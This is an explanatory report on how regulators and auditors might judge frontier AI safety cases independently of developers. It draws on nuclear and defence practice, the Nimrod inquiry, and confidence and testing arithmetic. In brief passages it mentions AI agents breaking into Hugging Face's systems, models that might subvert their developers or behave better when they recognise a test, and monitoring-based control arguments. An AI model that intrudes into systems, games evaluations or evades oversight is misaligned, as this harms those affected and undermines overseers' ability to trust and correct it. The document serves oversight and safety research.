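# Judging Frontier AI Safety Cases by Standards Independent of Their Developers

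## What is an AI safety case, and what would it mean to judge one independently?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds the system normally writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to put the system into service, and other people decide whether to accept it. Safety cases have long been routine in nuclear power and aviation. Since about 2024, researchers have been adapting them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began incorporating them into its decisions about training and release.

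Deciding whether to accept such an argument is hard because an AI company knows much more about its model than a regulator, an auditor or its own board does, and has a financial stake in the decision. Outsiders therefore need some standard for telling a good safety argument from a bad one. If only the people who write these arguments know what a good one looks like, bringing in outsiders may not achieve much.

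### What a reviewer receives

A safety case has three parts: a claim the developer makes, the data and documents the developer offers as evidence, and an argument that explains why that evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety engineers as wanting the argument to be "defensible" and the system to be "acceptably safe" in its context, which is a more modest standard than safe without qualification.

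Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, split the claim further into an objective (what "safe enough" means, perhaps a limit on the probability of a given disaster) and a scope (the conditions under which the claim holds, such as who can use the model and with what safeguards). They also insist that a safety case must be more than a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices. The claim has to be about the outcome, because a developer could run every test that the field recommends and still have a dangerous model. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, and the developer has to make the argument that it is safe.

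Here is a small example, for an imaginary model called M. It is an inability argument, which means that it tries to show that M is safe because M lacks the capability to do the harm in question. The top claim is that over the next twelve months, with M on offer to anyone who opens an online account, the probability that M enables a biological attack killing a thousand people or more is below one in ten million. (Buhl and colleagues use a threshold of this size in their own sketch.) Five sub-claims hold it up:

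1. A red team, meaning people whose job is to think like attackers, has worked out how someone might use M for such an attack, and has done so about as well as real attackers would.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, harmless stand-ins such as finding the mistakes in a written laboratory protocol, and a model that fails these tasks could not carry any of the attack plans through.
3. M fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has trained it on human demonstrations of how to do them.
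4. That extra training brings out whatever ability M has.
5. M will go on failing for the whole twelve months, whatever software its users build around it.

The list condenses six steps that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives as the standard structure of an inability argument. The reviewer finds evidence under each sub-claim. The evidence that M fails the tasks is a test report in which M solved 6 of 60 and people with laboratory training solved 45. The evidence for the claim about the red team is a record of who took part and which experts they consulted. The evidence for the claim about the coming year is a forecast of how much tools and prompting will improve M, with a promise to write a new safety case once M has improved by that much.

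The argument is the reasoning that connects these documents to the claims, and without it the reviewer has only test results. It has to include reasons why 6 of 60 is low enough, and why a model that cannot correct a protocol on paper would not help a person at a laboratory bench.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. For example, an outside tester might connect M to a search tool, let it try each task twenty times, keep the best answer, and get 38 of 60. This result casts doubt on the claim that M fails the tasks, and even more doubt on the claim that the developer's training had brought out all that M could do. It doesn't affect the red team's list of attacks. The developer might reply, perhaps correctly, that the search tool found the answers and M merely copied them. To judge that reply, the reviewer has to know something about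 how models behave with tools, which the safety case may not explain.

The weak point in the example would also arise in a real safety case. Clymer and colleagues say the red team's competence could be the hardest step to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find the best possible scaffolding (the software people wrap around a model to make it more useful). They suggest that a developer could either argue that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or watch for them and reassess.

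Even a better test would leave a gap in the example. Sixty tasks cannot measure a probability of one in ten million, so the reviewer has to rely on the argument to connect the test results to that target. The target itself is not settled either. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the period of deployment as an example of an acceptable threshold, which for a one-year period is ten thousand times looser. Both figures are illustrations, and the two papers define the catastrophe slightly differently, but a reviewer would still have to use some number.

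### How the idea reached AI, and who writes these arguments now

Inability is one of four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues distinguish. A control argument is that the model might be able to do harm if left alone, but monitoring, restricted access and similar measures would stop it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do harm despite such measures but reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument relies on the judgment of AI advisers, once people have grounds to think those advisers are at least as credible as human decision-makers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in roughly that order as models grew stronger.

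Later the same year, Buhl and colleagues focused more on procedure. They proposed that a developer write a safety case before each major decision, that an internal or external reviewer examine it, and that it then go to whoever makes the decision, such as a board of directors or a regulator. They note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance, although practitioners mostly think they are effective.

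At that time developers had safety frameworks, company-wide policies for managing severe risks rather than arguments about any one system. For example, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group of leaders recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject them, and a board committee oversaw the decisions.

The change came in September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would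 be difficult. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The guidelines did not cover deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

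It is debatable whether the documents are safety cases. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that OpenAI's list, fully carried out, would be far ahead of existing practice, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Buhl and colleagues make a similar point about checklists. The list's technical parts cover alignment (training the model to act as intended), containment and monitoring, none of which depends on the model being too weak to do damage. These measures could support control and trustworthiness arguments, so the progression that Clymer and colleagues foresaw seems to be under way, at least at OpenAI.

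Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports instead. These describe the risks of its models and explain why it judges those risks acceptable, usually in a looser form than a safety case. Google DeepMind has a safety framework that sets alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company's own governance bodies approve the response. Its researchers have also published a safety case.

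### Two kinds of independence

"Independent review" can mean that the reviewer has no stake in the result, or that the standard the reviewer applies does not come from the developer's own practice. A review can easily meet one of these conditions without the other, but most of the public argument in 2026 has been about the reviewer's independence.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which test AI models or study their inner workings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway through training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that the engagements are short pilots without access to the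 company's Slack messages. None of the engagements checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

These disputes are reasonable, but settling them all in the critics' favor would not guarantee an independent standard. Apollo has undertaken to assess four claims, one of which is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not get the models to subvert their developers. Even with access to all of OpenAI's documents and no financial tie to the company, an Apollo team would still have to decide how strong an evaluation must be before a clean result means anything. If the team required only that evaluations be as strong as the ones leading laboratories run, it would be an independent reviewer applying the developers' own standard.

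The agreement that six companies reached with the White House in December has the same shape in plainer form. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. So the auditor arrives a month before the standards do, and the standards are the company's own. (The pledges are voluntary, and no date binds the auditors to finish.)

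A standard shared by several companies would be some improvement, since no single developer could bend it to suit one model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to write such standards without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be modelled on the self-regulatory body that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. The plans also include accreditation for independent auditors, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. These auditors might have no stake in any one company's result, but they would still apply standards written by the industry they audit.

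A reviewer who isn't independent can also apply an independent standard. The OpenAI employee who writes the dissent against a colleague's safety case is not independent of the company, but could still use a standard that OpenAI had no part in setting. In-house inspectors routinely do this when they check welds against a national code.

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer can use a safety case to show that it followed its own safety framework, but that the case must also justify the framework. It has to explain why a model that stays under the framework's thresholds is safe enough. A reviewer who only checks compliance has accepted the developer's standard without examining it.

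### Respectable standards and separable ones

In this report, a standard is respectable if it has its own justification and distinguishes well-supported safety arguments from badly supported ones. A standard is separable if people can state, apply and justify it without relying on the practice or verdicts of those they are judging.

The standard "Every safety case must run to at least two hundred pages" is separable, since anyone can count pages, but it is not respectable, because length has little to do with whether the argument is good. "The developer's most experienced safety researcher finds the argument convincing" might well be respectable, if the researcher is honest and has good judgement, but it is not separable. A regulator would like a standard with both properties, and it is not obvious that any nontrivial ones exist.

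Separability is also too coarse as it stands, because a standard can depend on practitioners in several ways. It breaks into four questions, a division that is this reference's own:

- Where does the standard come from?
- Do its terms make sense to outsiders?
- Can outsiders apply it?
- Can anyone validate it without the practitioners' own verdicts?

One standard any reviewer of M would want is that the developer must have tried hard enough to get the model to succeed at the proxy tasks. This work is called elicitation.

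The standard of training on human demonstrations comes from inside the field. Clymer and colleagues called it the gold standard for inability arguments in 2024, which reflects the best method practitioners knew at the time. A regulator who adopts it also inherits the field's blind spots, and should at least ask whether developers chose a standard they already met. But the justification for it is partly independent of developers. If a model has seen worked demonstrations of a task and still fails, that is strong evidence of inability, at least for the approaches the demonstrations covered. Knowing the standard's origin helps a regulator see where to look for self-interest, but does not settle whether the standard is sound.

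A patient outsider can learn what elicitation and scaffolding are in a few minutes. The meaning of "hard enough" is less clear, and a regulator would need to define it before writing it into a rule or explaining to a company why its safety case failed.

The outside tester's result of 38 out of 60 is hard to use when applying the standard, because someone has to judge whether M's performance with a search tool and twenty attempts shows M's ability or the tool's. If the reviewer lacks only access to the model, a law can provide it, and money and training can provide some of any missing skill. But if the judgment takes skill that practitioners cannot fully put into words, the reviewer will end up asking a practitioner, and the standard will not be separate in practice.

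Validation looks like the hardest of the four. The ordinary way to check a standard is to see whether the arguments that pass it turn out to be right, but a disaster with a probability of one in ten million a year is too rare to provide that record in any practical length of time. Checking the standard against experienced practitioners' opinions of the same safety cases would bring back the judgments it was meant to avoid relying on. Two other tests may help. One could plant known errors in a safety case and count how many reviewers catch with and without the standard, or see whether models judged to lack dangerous capabilities still appear to lack them when other people test them. Either would yield some evidence other than expert opinion, though about smaller matters than catastrophe.

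A standard can do well on some of these questions and badly on others, and the remedies differ. It would be serious if all the standards that matter failed on application and validation, because a regulator would then have no means of its own for judging a safety case. It could accept whatever the laboratories' experts accept. Hiring those experts away from the laboratories would remove their stake in the result, but they would bring the laboratories' standards with them. The regulator could instead refuse to accept any safety case, which would at least be consistent with the presumption that the system is unsafe. But it would then reject sound arguments along with unsound ones, because it couldn't tell them apart.

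## What do safety assessors in other industries look for?

Regulators in older industries have faced a version of this problem for about sixty years. A nuclear inspector has to judge a company's argument about accidents too rare to count, when the company knows its plant far better than the inspector does. British regulators and engineers have published the criteria they use, and inquiries and critics have described how reviewers with such criteria can still make mistakes.

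### How safety cases spread

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount. Operators there need a licence to run a nuclear installation, and a standard condition of the licence requires an adequate safety case. The state sets the goal and the operator has to show how it meets it. In a prescriptive regime, by contrast, the state lists the equipment and procedures it wants and checks that the operator has them.

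The offshore oil industry followed after explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations came in 1992. Cullen later led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, and wrote that such regimes should make people think "as actively as they can" about reducing risks. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, repeats the line in its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (2026).

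In 1996 the Ministry of Defence replaced an interim safety standard from 1991 with *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, which engineers call 00-56. At the end of 2004 the ministry stopped mandating specific processes and told suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, writes that this gave suppliers more flexibility. It presumably also made the assessor's job harder, because checking that a supplier followed a process is easier than deciding whether an argument is compelling.

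### What a nuclear inspector checks

Eight principles in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) concern safety cases. A case should be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". Its authors should identify "areas of optimism and uncertainty, together with their significance". The operator should not use the case for "back-fitting an argument" to decisions it has already made.

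The operator also has to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR therefore expects the operator to document every option it considered and to justify the ones it chose. An inspector can learn something from that list without knowing much physics, such as whether the operator considered more than one option.

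ONR's guide for inspectors goes further and names nine qualities of an adequate safety case, with symptoms of trouble drawn from experience. These six seem the most relevant to AI:

| Quality | What the authors should do | A symptom of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Describe the plant, people and processes as they are now | The authors don't know the facility, or overlook the combined effect of many modifications |
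| Complete | Cover all activities, faults and hazards | The authors justify the risk after the decision, in a section "bolted on" at the end |
| Evidential | Support claims with verifiable evidence, and show how far the result depends on key assumptions | The authors invoke expert judgement "without sufficient rigour and challenge" |
| Robust | Apply sound principles, such as several layers of defence | The authors rely on probabilities or staff procedures to make up for weak engineering |
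| Balanced | Explain strengths and weaknesses openly | A "good news culture", in which authors play down difficulties |
| Implementable | State the limits and rules that operators must follow | The requirements lie scattered through the text |

The symptoms are more useful to an outsider than the qualities. Any careful reader can see whether a safety case states its assumptions or lists the operating limits in one place. Noticing that it omits a fault is much harder, because the reader has to know what faults such a plant can have.

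ONR deals with this partly by looking beyond the document. Its inspectors can visit the plant to check that the safety case describes it accurately. They read only a sample of the material, and how much they read depends partly on how far they trust the operator's management and its process for producing safety cases. ONR wants that process to include review by people who did not write the case. It also wants specific protection against deadlines, commercial pressure and incentive schemes, any of which could spoil many safety cases at once.

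It also requires the process to be as reliable as the claims it produces. If one in a hundred of a developer's safety cases contains a serious mistake, a reader cannot take a claimed risk of one in ten million at face value, because the chance that the argument is wrong is far larger than that risk.

None of this turns the principles into a test that anyone could run. In the consultation draft of a new edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), they are a reference set from which the inspector chooses what applies. The draft also lets an operator depart from them if it can show equivalent safety. (It covers AI too, though only as an author: operators should tell the reader where AI has substantially influenced a safety case.)

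### What the defence standard adds

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the Ministry of Defence's standard 00-56, whose 2007 issue requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The argument has to be stronger for a system that is riskier, more complex or less familiar. Frontier AI would call for a strong argument on all three grounds.

Contractors must also provide diverse evidence, so that a mistake in one piece does not invalidate the whole argument. The developer of M, the imaginary AI model, argues that the model cannot help with a biological attack. Running the same sixty tasks again would add little support, because any flaw in the tasks would affect both runs. A trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with M's help would add more.

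The current issue (2023) of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard requires contractors to carry out engineering work that is "capable of detecting counter-evidence", meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. A reviewer can likewise ask any developer what result would have counted against its claim, and whether its tests would have found it. (Philosophers of science call a stricter version of this idea severe testing.) Where the evidence falls short, the standard requires the contractor to give its reasons for operating the system anyway and explain how it will reduce the remaining risk.

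The ministry distinguishes two kinds of auditor. The contractor appoints one to check that it has followed its own safety plan. The ministry can appoint another, who may also assess whether the plan was good. In the 2007 issue, an auditor employed by the ministry could enter all premises and see all records that the ministry's responsible official thought necessary. The 2023 issue provides for "reasonable access" to the project's safety information, which seems to be less access than before.

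The 2023 issue also covers machine learning. A contractor may be unable to trace a safety requirement to a particular part of a trained system, and must then argue another way that the system meets it. If an autonomous system does something unexpected, the contractor must decide whether the behaviour is part of the design or is counter-evidence. That distinction could be hard to draw for a general-purpose language model, because its developer never specified most of what it does.

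How much evidence is enough is still an open question. A conference paper on the standard, *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, calls it one of the most subtle in building a safety argument.

### Assurance 2.0, step by step

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, have tried to give a more exact answer. They set out their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), and outside engineers have since applied it to a safety case from Google DeepMind. The method is easier to follow with M as the example.

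The reviewer first checks logical validity, which means checking whether the top claim would have to be true if every sub-claim were true. M's safety case fails this test. The developer claims that its red team looked for attack plans about as well as real attackers would, but an attacker could still find a plan that the red team missed. A reviewer needs patience to find this gap, but doesn't need to know biology. To close it, the developer has to add a claim that M would not help with missed plans either, and then support that claim.

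An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are also true, so the reviewer turns next to the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a test measured from what the developer infers. "M solved 6 of 60 tasks" is a measurement. "M lacks the skill" is an inference, and to judge it the reviewer has to ask how well the result distinguishes a model without the skill from a model that has it. Bayes' theorem turns this into arithmetic:

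odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the reviewer is initially 50% confident that M lacks the skill, which is odds of 1 to 1. If M lacks it, the chance of a low score is 95%. If M has it, a careless tester might still get a low score 60% of the time, because of poor prompts or too few attempts. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.58, so a low score raises the reviewer's confidence to about 61%. With a tester so thorough that a capable M would score low only 5% of the time, the ratio is 19, and the same low score raises confidence to 95%.

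It would take seven careless tests with independent errors to provide as much evidence as one thorough test. The conclusion also depends on the reviewer's starting point. A reviewer who presumes that M is dangerous, and gives the developer's claim only a 10% chance, ends up at 15% after the careless test and 68% after the thorough one.

The 0.60 or the 0.05 is hard to get. A developer can report a score of 6 out of 60 without knowing how often its test misses a capable model. It could find out by running the same test on models that have already shown the skill elsewhere. An outsider can at least ask for that figure, and if the developer has never tried to estimate it, nobody knows how strongly the low score suggests that the model lacks the skill.

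The reviewer then searches for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby want these recorded in the safety case along with the answers, so that later reviewers can see which doubts have already been dealt with. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving the job to challengers from outside the company as well as inside, whose explicit goal is to find flaws. It also recommends prioritizing the doubts by how much damage each could do, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve.

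Some doubts will remain. For example, nobody can know in advance how much better M's users will get at prompting it over the next year. The developer has to list these doubts and argue that they are minor, both individually and combined.

Bloomfield and Rushby aim for indefeasibility, a term from the theory of knowledge. This means the reviewer should be confident that no credible doubt remains that could overturn the decision. Much depends on who decides which doubts are credible. An engineer at a leading laboratory may dismiss a doubt that an outsider takes seriously, and may well be right. The dismissal is on record, so others can challenge it, but they may need the engineer's knowledge to do so.

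### Putting a number on the whole argument

Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities to the whole argument only once the logic holds. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a seven-part fragment of a template safety case about cyberattacks. Because all seven parts had to hold, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the overall claim (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95).

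M's case has five sub-claims. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each should be only about 77% sure that all five are true, if the doubts are unrelated. Even if the doubts are related, they add up to at most 25%, so the reviewer should be at least 75% sure. These percentages measure confidence in the argument, not the one-in-ten-million risk that the argument is about.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such high confidence in claims about the future, though they think several different arguments for the same claim might help. They also propose estimating the individual probabilities by having language models act as a panel of experts. Other people can rerun such a panel and see how it reached its figures, which is an improvement on one engineer's hunch, but the figures may still be wrong.

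Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed many techniques for putting a number on confidence in a safety argument in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors had usually offered an example in which the answer looked plausible, but had not run controlled experiments or checked their technique against history. Graydon and Holloway then showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers.

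A method that averages confidence across hazards can hide one that the developer has ignored. If the developer has dealt with nineteen of twenty hazards to 99% confidence and done nothing about the twentieth, the average is still 94%, even though the twentieth might be the one that kills people.

Arithmetic of this kind is more useful for catching a bad safety case, such as one that claims near certainty but rests on a dozen steps that are each only likely. I don't expect it to certify a safety case.

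### How much a clean test record proves

Another calculation requires only the number of tests. Suppose a tester runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the result. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

3,000 clean trials support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A claim of less than one in a million would take about three million clean trials. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%. Even 0.1% may be high, since a model that handles a million conversations a day could then fail in a thousand of them.

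The rule assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. AI tests can easily violate both assumptions. If a tester writes thirty prompts and makes a hundred small variations of each, the model may treat all the variations alike. The tester then has closer to thirty trials than 3,000, and a bound of about 10%. Real users may also differ from the tester, particularly attackers, who search for inputs that make the model fail and reuse them. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test.

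Nuclear engineers could not show that they meet their targets by counting accidents either. In its draft principles, ONR generally treats the risk of a site accident that kills a hundred or more people as unacceptable above one in 100,000 a year. Below one in ten million a year, its inspectors stop pressing for improvements if the estimate is credible. By the rule of three, a site would need to run for thirty million years without such an accident to show that its risk was below the lower figure.

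Engineers estimate how often a nuclear plant's pumps, valves and human operators fail, and combine the estimates in a model of the whole plant. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation also asks for several independent barriers, and warns inspectors about companies that rely too heavily on the probabilities. An AI developer can do some of this for the safeguards around one of its models, such as monitoring and access controls, but the model itself has no parts with known failure rates.

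### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, then exploded, killing all fourteen people aboard. Its manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the preceding years.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaping fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The safety case included the danger from that duct in a long list of hazards, but nobody had assessed it properly. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including this one, and did not tell the ministry how many it had left that way. The project team later rated the fire risk as tolerable.

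The safety case also had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not read BAE Systems' reports or otherwise checked the work, had sent a poorly briefed representative to a crucial meeting, and had then indicated that it was satisfied. QinetiQ was independent and had engineers who understood aircraft, but even a conscientious reader without engineering training could probably have asked why so many hazards were still open.

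Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years. Writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety", meaning a safety case that merely confirms, in bureaucratic form, what everyone already believes.

ONR gives its inspectors Haddon-Cave's list of common failings in safety cases. Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft produce long reports, partly to justify their invoices and partly for the "thud factor". Auditors look at the process and ignore the substance. The people who fly and maintain the aircraft have no say. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

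The list also draws on Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who described several of these traps in 2008, the year before the inquiry reported. One is the "apologetic safety case", whose authors explain away a defect because a redesign would cost too much. Another is an imbalance of skills, in which companies have people who can build a safety argument but too few who can challenge one.

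### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. In the test on M, people writing a safety case have much more reason to think about the 0.95 than the 0.60.

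Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias is real. Some build opposition into the method, as Bloomfield and Rushby do with defeaters and the Ministry of Defence does with counter-evidence. Defenders also argue that a company filling in a prescriptive checklist wants to pass just as much, and that its reasoning is harder to criticise because nobody has to write it down. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

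The replies seem right about what a good safety case would contain, but they are less convincing about whether companies will produce one. The Nimrod programme's official critic, for example, did not read the reports. Critics are effective only if they have time, access and a reason to look for faults, and a method cannot give them these.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

There is very little direct evidence that safety cases reduce risk. Accidents are too rare for a simple comparison. A country with twenty reactors, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident in any year, would average 0.2 serious accidents per century. If safety cases halved the risk, the average would fall to 0.1, and most likely nobody would see a difference.

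Safety cases also tend to be introduced alongside other reforms. After Piper Alpha, Britain moved offshore safety to a different regulator and companies refitted their platforms, so any later improvement could have had several causes. An industry can have a good safety record without safety cases. Commercial aviation is extremely safe, and manufacturers certify aircraft software largely against DO-178C, a standard that sets how much assurance work each level of risk requires.

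In the Nimrod inquiry, Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. That is one expert judgement, made with hindsight, but it suggests that writing a safety case properly can uncover a fatal hazard. It is weaker support for requiring safety cases from AI companies, because some may do the work badly, as BAE Systems did.

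## Which criteria have been proposed for frontier AI?

AI does not yet have an equivalent of the nuclear regulator's principles. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in a frontier developer's safety case. Researchers have since proposed several sets of criteria, which variously cover the argument in a safety case, the engineering behind it, the research it relies on, or the company's policies. A reviewer can infer little about the others from a good score on one.

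### Checking the argument

Barrett and colleagues studied a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. In the template, the developer claims that its model would not help anyone carry out conventional attacks and poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The researchers used Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, to draw up a checklist of nineteen questions for finding defeaters.

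Some of the questions test the safety case's logic. For example, a developer might use "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) in a stricter sense in its top claim than in the claims below it, or cite a test that its staff designed on the assumption that the model lacks the ability in question. Other questions deal with bias, such as whether the team chose a proxy task so hard that even a capable model would fail.

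Questions like these are useful even to a reader who knows nothing about machine learning. Barrett and colleagues filled in part of the template with an invented example, in which the company could notice a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days, and no new kind of attack had ever caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its discovery. Anyone can ask whether executives would switch off a profitable product that fast, or whether past attacks are a good guide to attacks with AI.

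A panel of fifty simulated experts, all copies of one language model, estimated that seven of eight doubts about the template were each 62% to 73% likely to hold up. However, the copies probably share the model's mistakes.

The checklist has no pass mark. Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how strong the evidence must be, and Barrett and colleagues conclude that practitioners will have to propose one for each system. A reviewer can therefore find no problems on any of the nineteen questions and still not know whether the evidence is strong enough.

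Even the vocabulary of safety cases is unsettled. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that teams may mean very different things by a "robustness claim". They offer a standard classification of claims, arguments and evidence, with templates for combining them. Under their proposal, government bodies or accredited third parties would validate each safety case by checking that it is consistent and complete and that its evidence is authentic. An outsider could plausibly do most of this, but completeness is harder to check because the reviewer has to know what is missing.

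Lee and colleagues also describe a suspect argument that developers often make, that an AI system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Nobody ever certified those people or software as safe, so any reader can ask how safe they were.

### Hazards and the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method behind it. In older industries, engineers begin by listing hazards, or potential sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the rest, and record what remains. An authorized person then accepts the remaining risk. Engineers develop the safety case from this work and continue it until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues say that AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong.

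They compare this with aerospace. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made over years of development, and its not crashing in testing is only part of the case for its safety.

The five sub-claims about M, the imaginary model, would do badly by this standard because they all concern what M can do once it is finished. A reviewer who followed Feakins and colleagues would also ask whether the developer had considered removing dangerous biology from the training data, and why it decided against this. Feakins and colleagues work through a similar example, in which the training data is too large for a developer to remove all knowledge relevant to weapons, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds further safeguards, and someone then has to accept the remaining risk. Even a reviewer with little knowledge of machine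 learning could see from a record of these decisions whether the developer had considered any alternatives.

The criticism seems fair for Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately focused on deployment decisions, and somewhat less fair for Buhl and colleagues, who briefly discuss earlier stages. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 covered training but left out deployment. Feakins and colleagues would presumably object to that as well, since they dislike separate safety cases for each stage.

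It is less clear which hazards belong on the list for a general-purpose model. Clymer and colleagues count only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goals becomes a hazard only once it could cause damage on that scale, and who should decide, but they don't settle the question.

They also oppose turning safety arguments into "hard standards", because a safety case is meant to let developers argue in whatever way suits their system. Yet they would welcome AI standards resembling safety integrity levels, which specify how much a safety function must reduce a risk. They apparently object to prescribing the argument in advance, and a regulator could still set the required risk reduction.

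### Grading the company

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%.

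These grades apply to a company's promises, not to an argument that a particular model is safe. M's developer could have an excellent framework, with clear thresholds and outside audits, and still test M badly, while a company with a poor framework could write a sound safety case for a weak model. If a regulator confused the two, a company could offer its good governance as evidence that a model was safe when nobody had examined the model properly.

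Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present but did not assess their quality. They point out that a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model, or with auditors who lack the necessary expertise. A company could also score well and then break its commitments. For example, xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public account of a model and its tests.

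Frameworks also score higher when their wording is explicit. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, while two other assessments, which also considered things like safety research and model cards, put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they agree.

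Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Without a stated limit, a reviewer has nothing to compare a safety case's top claim with.

### Scoring the research behind a safety case

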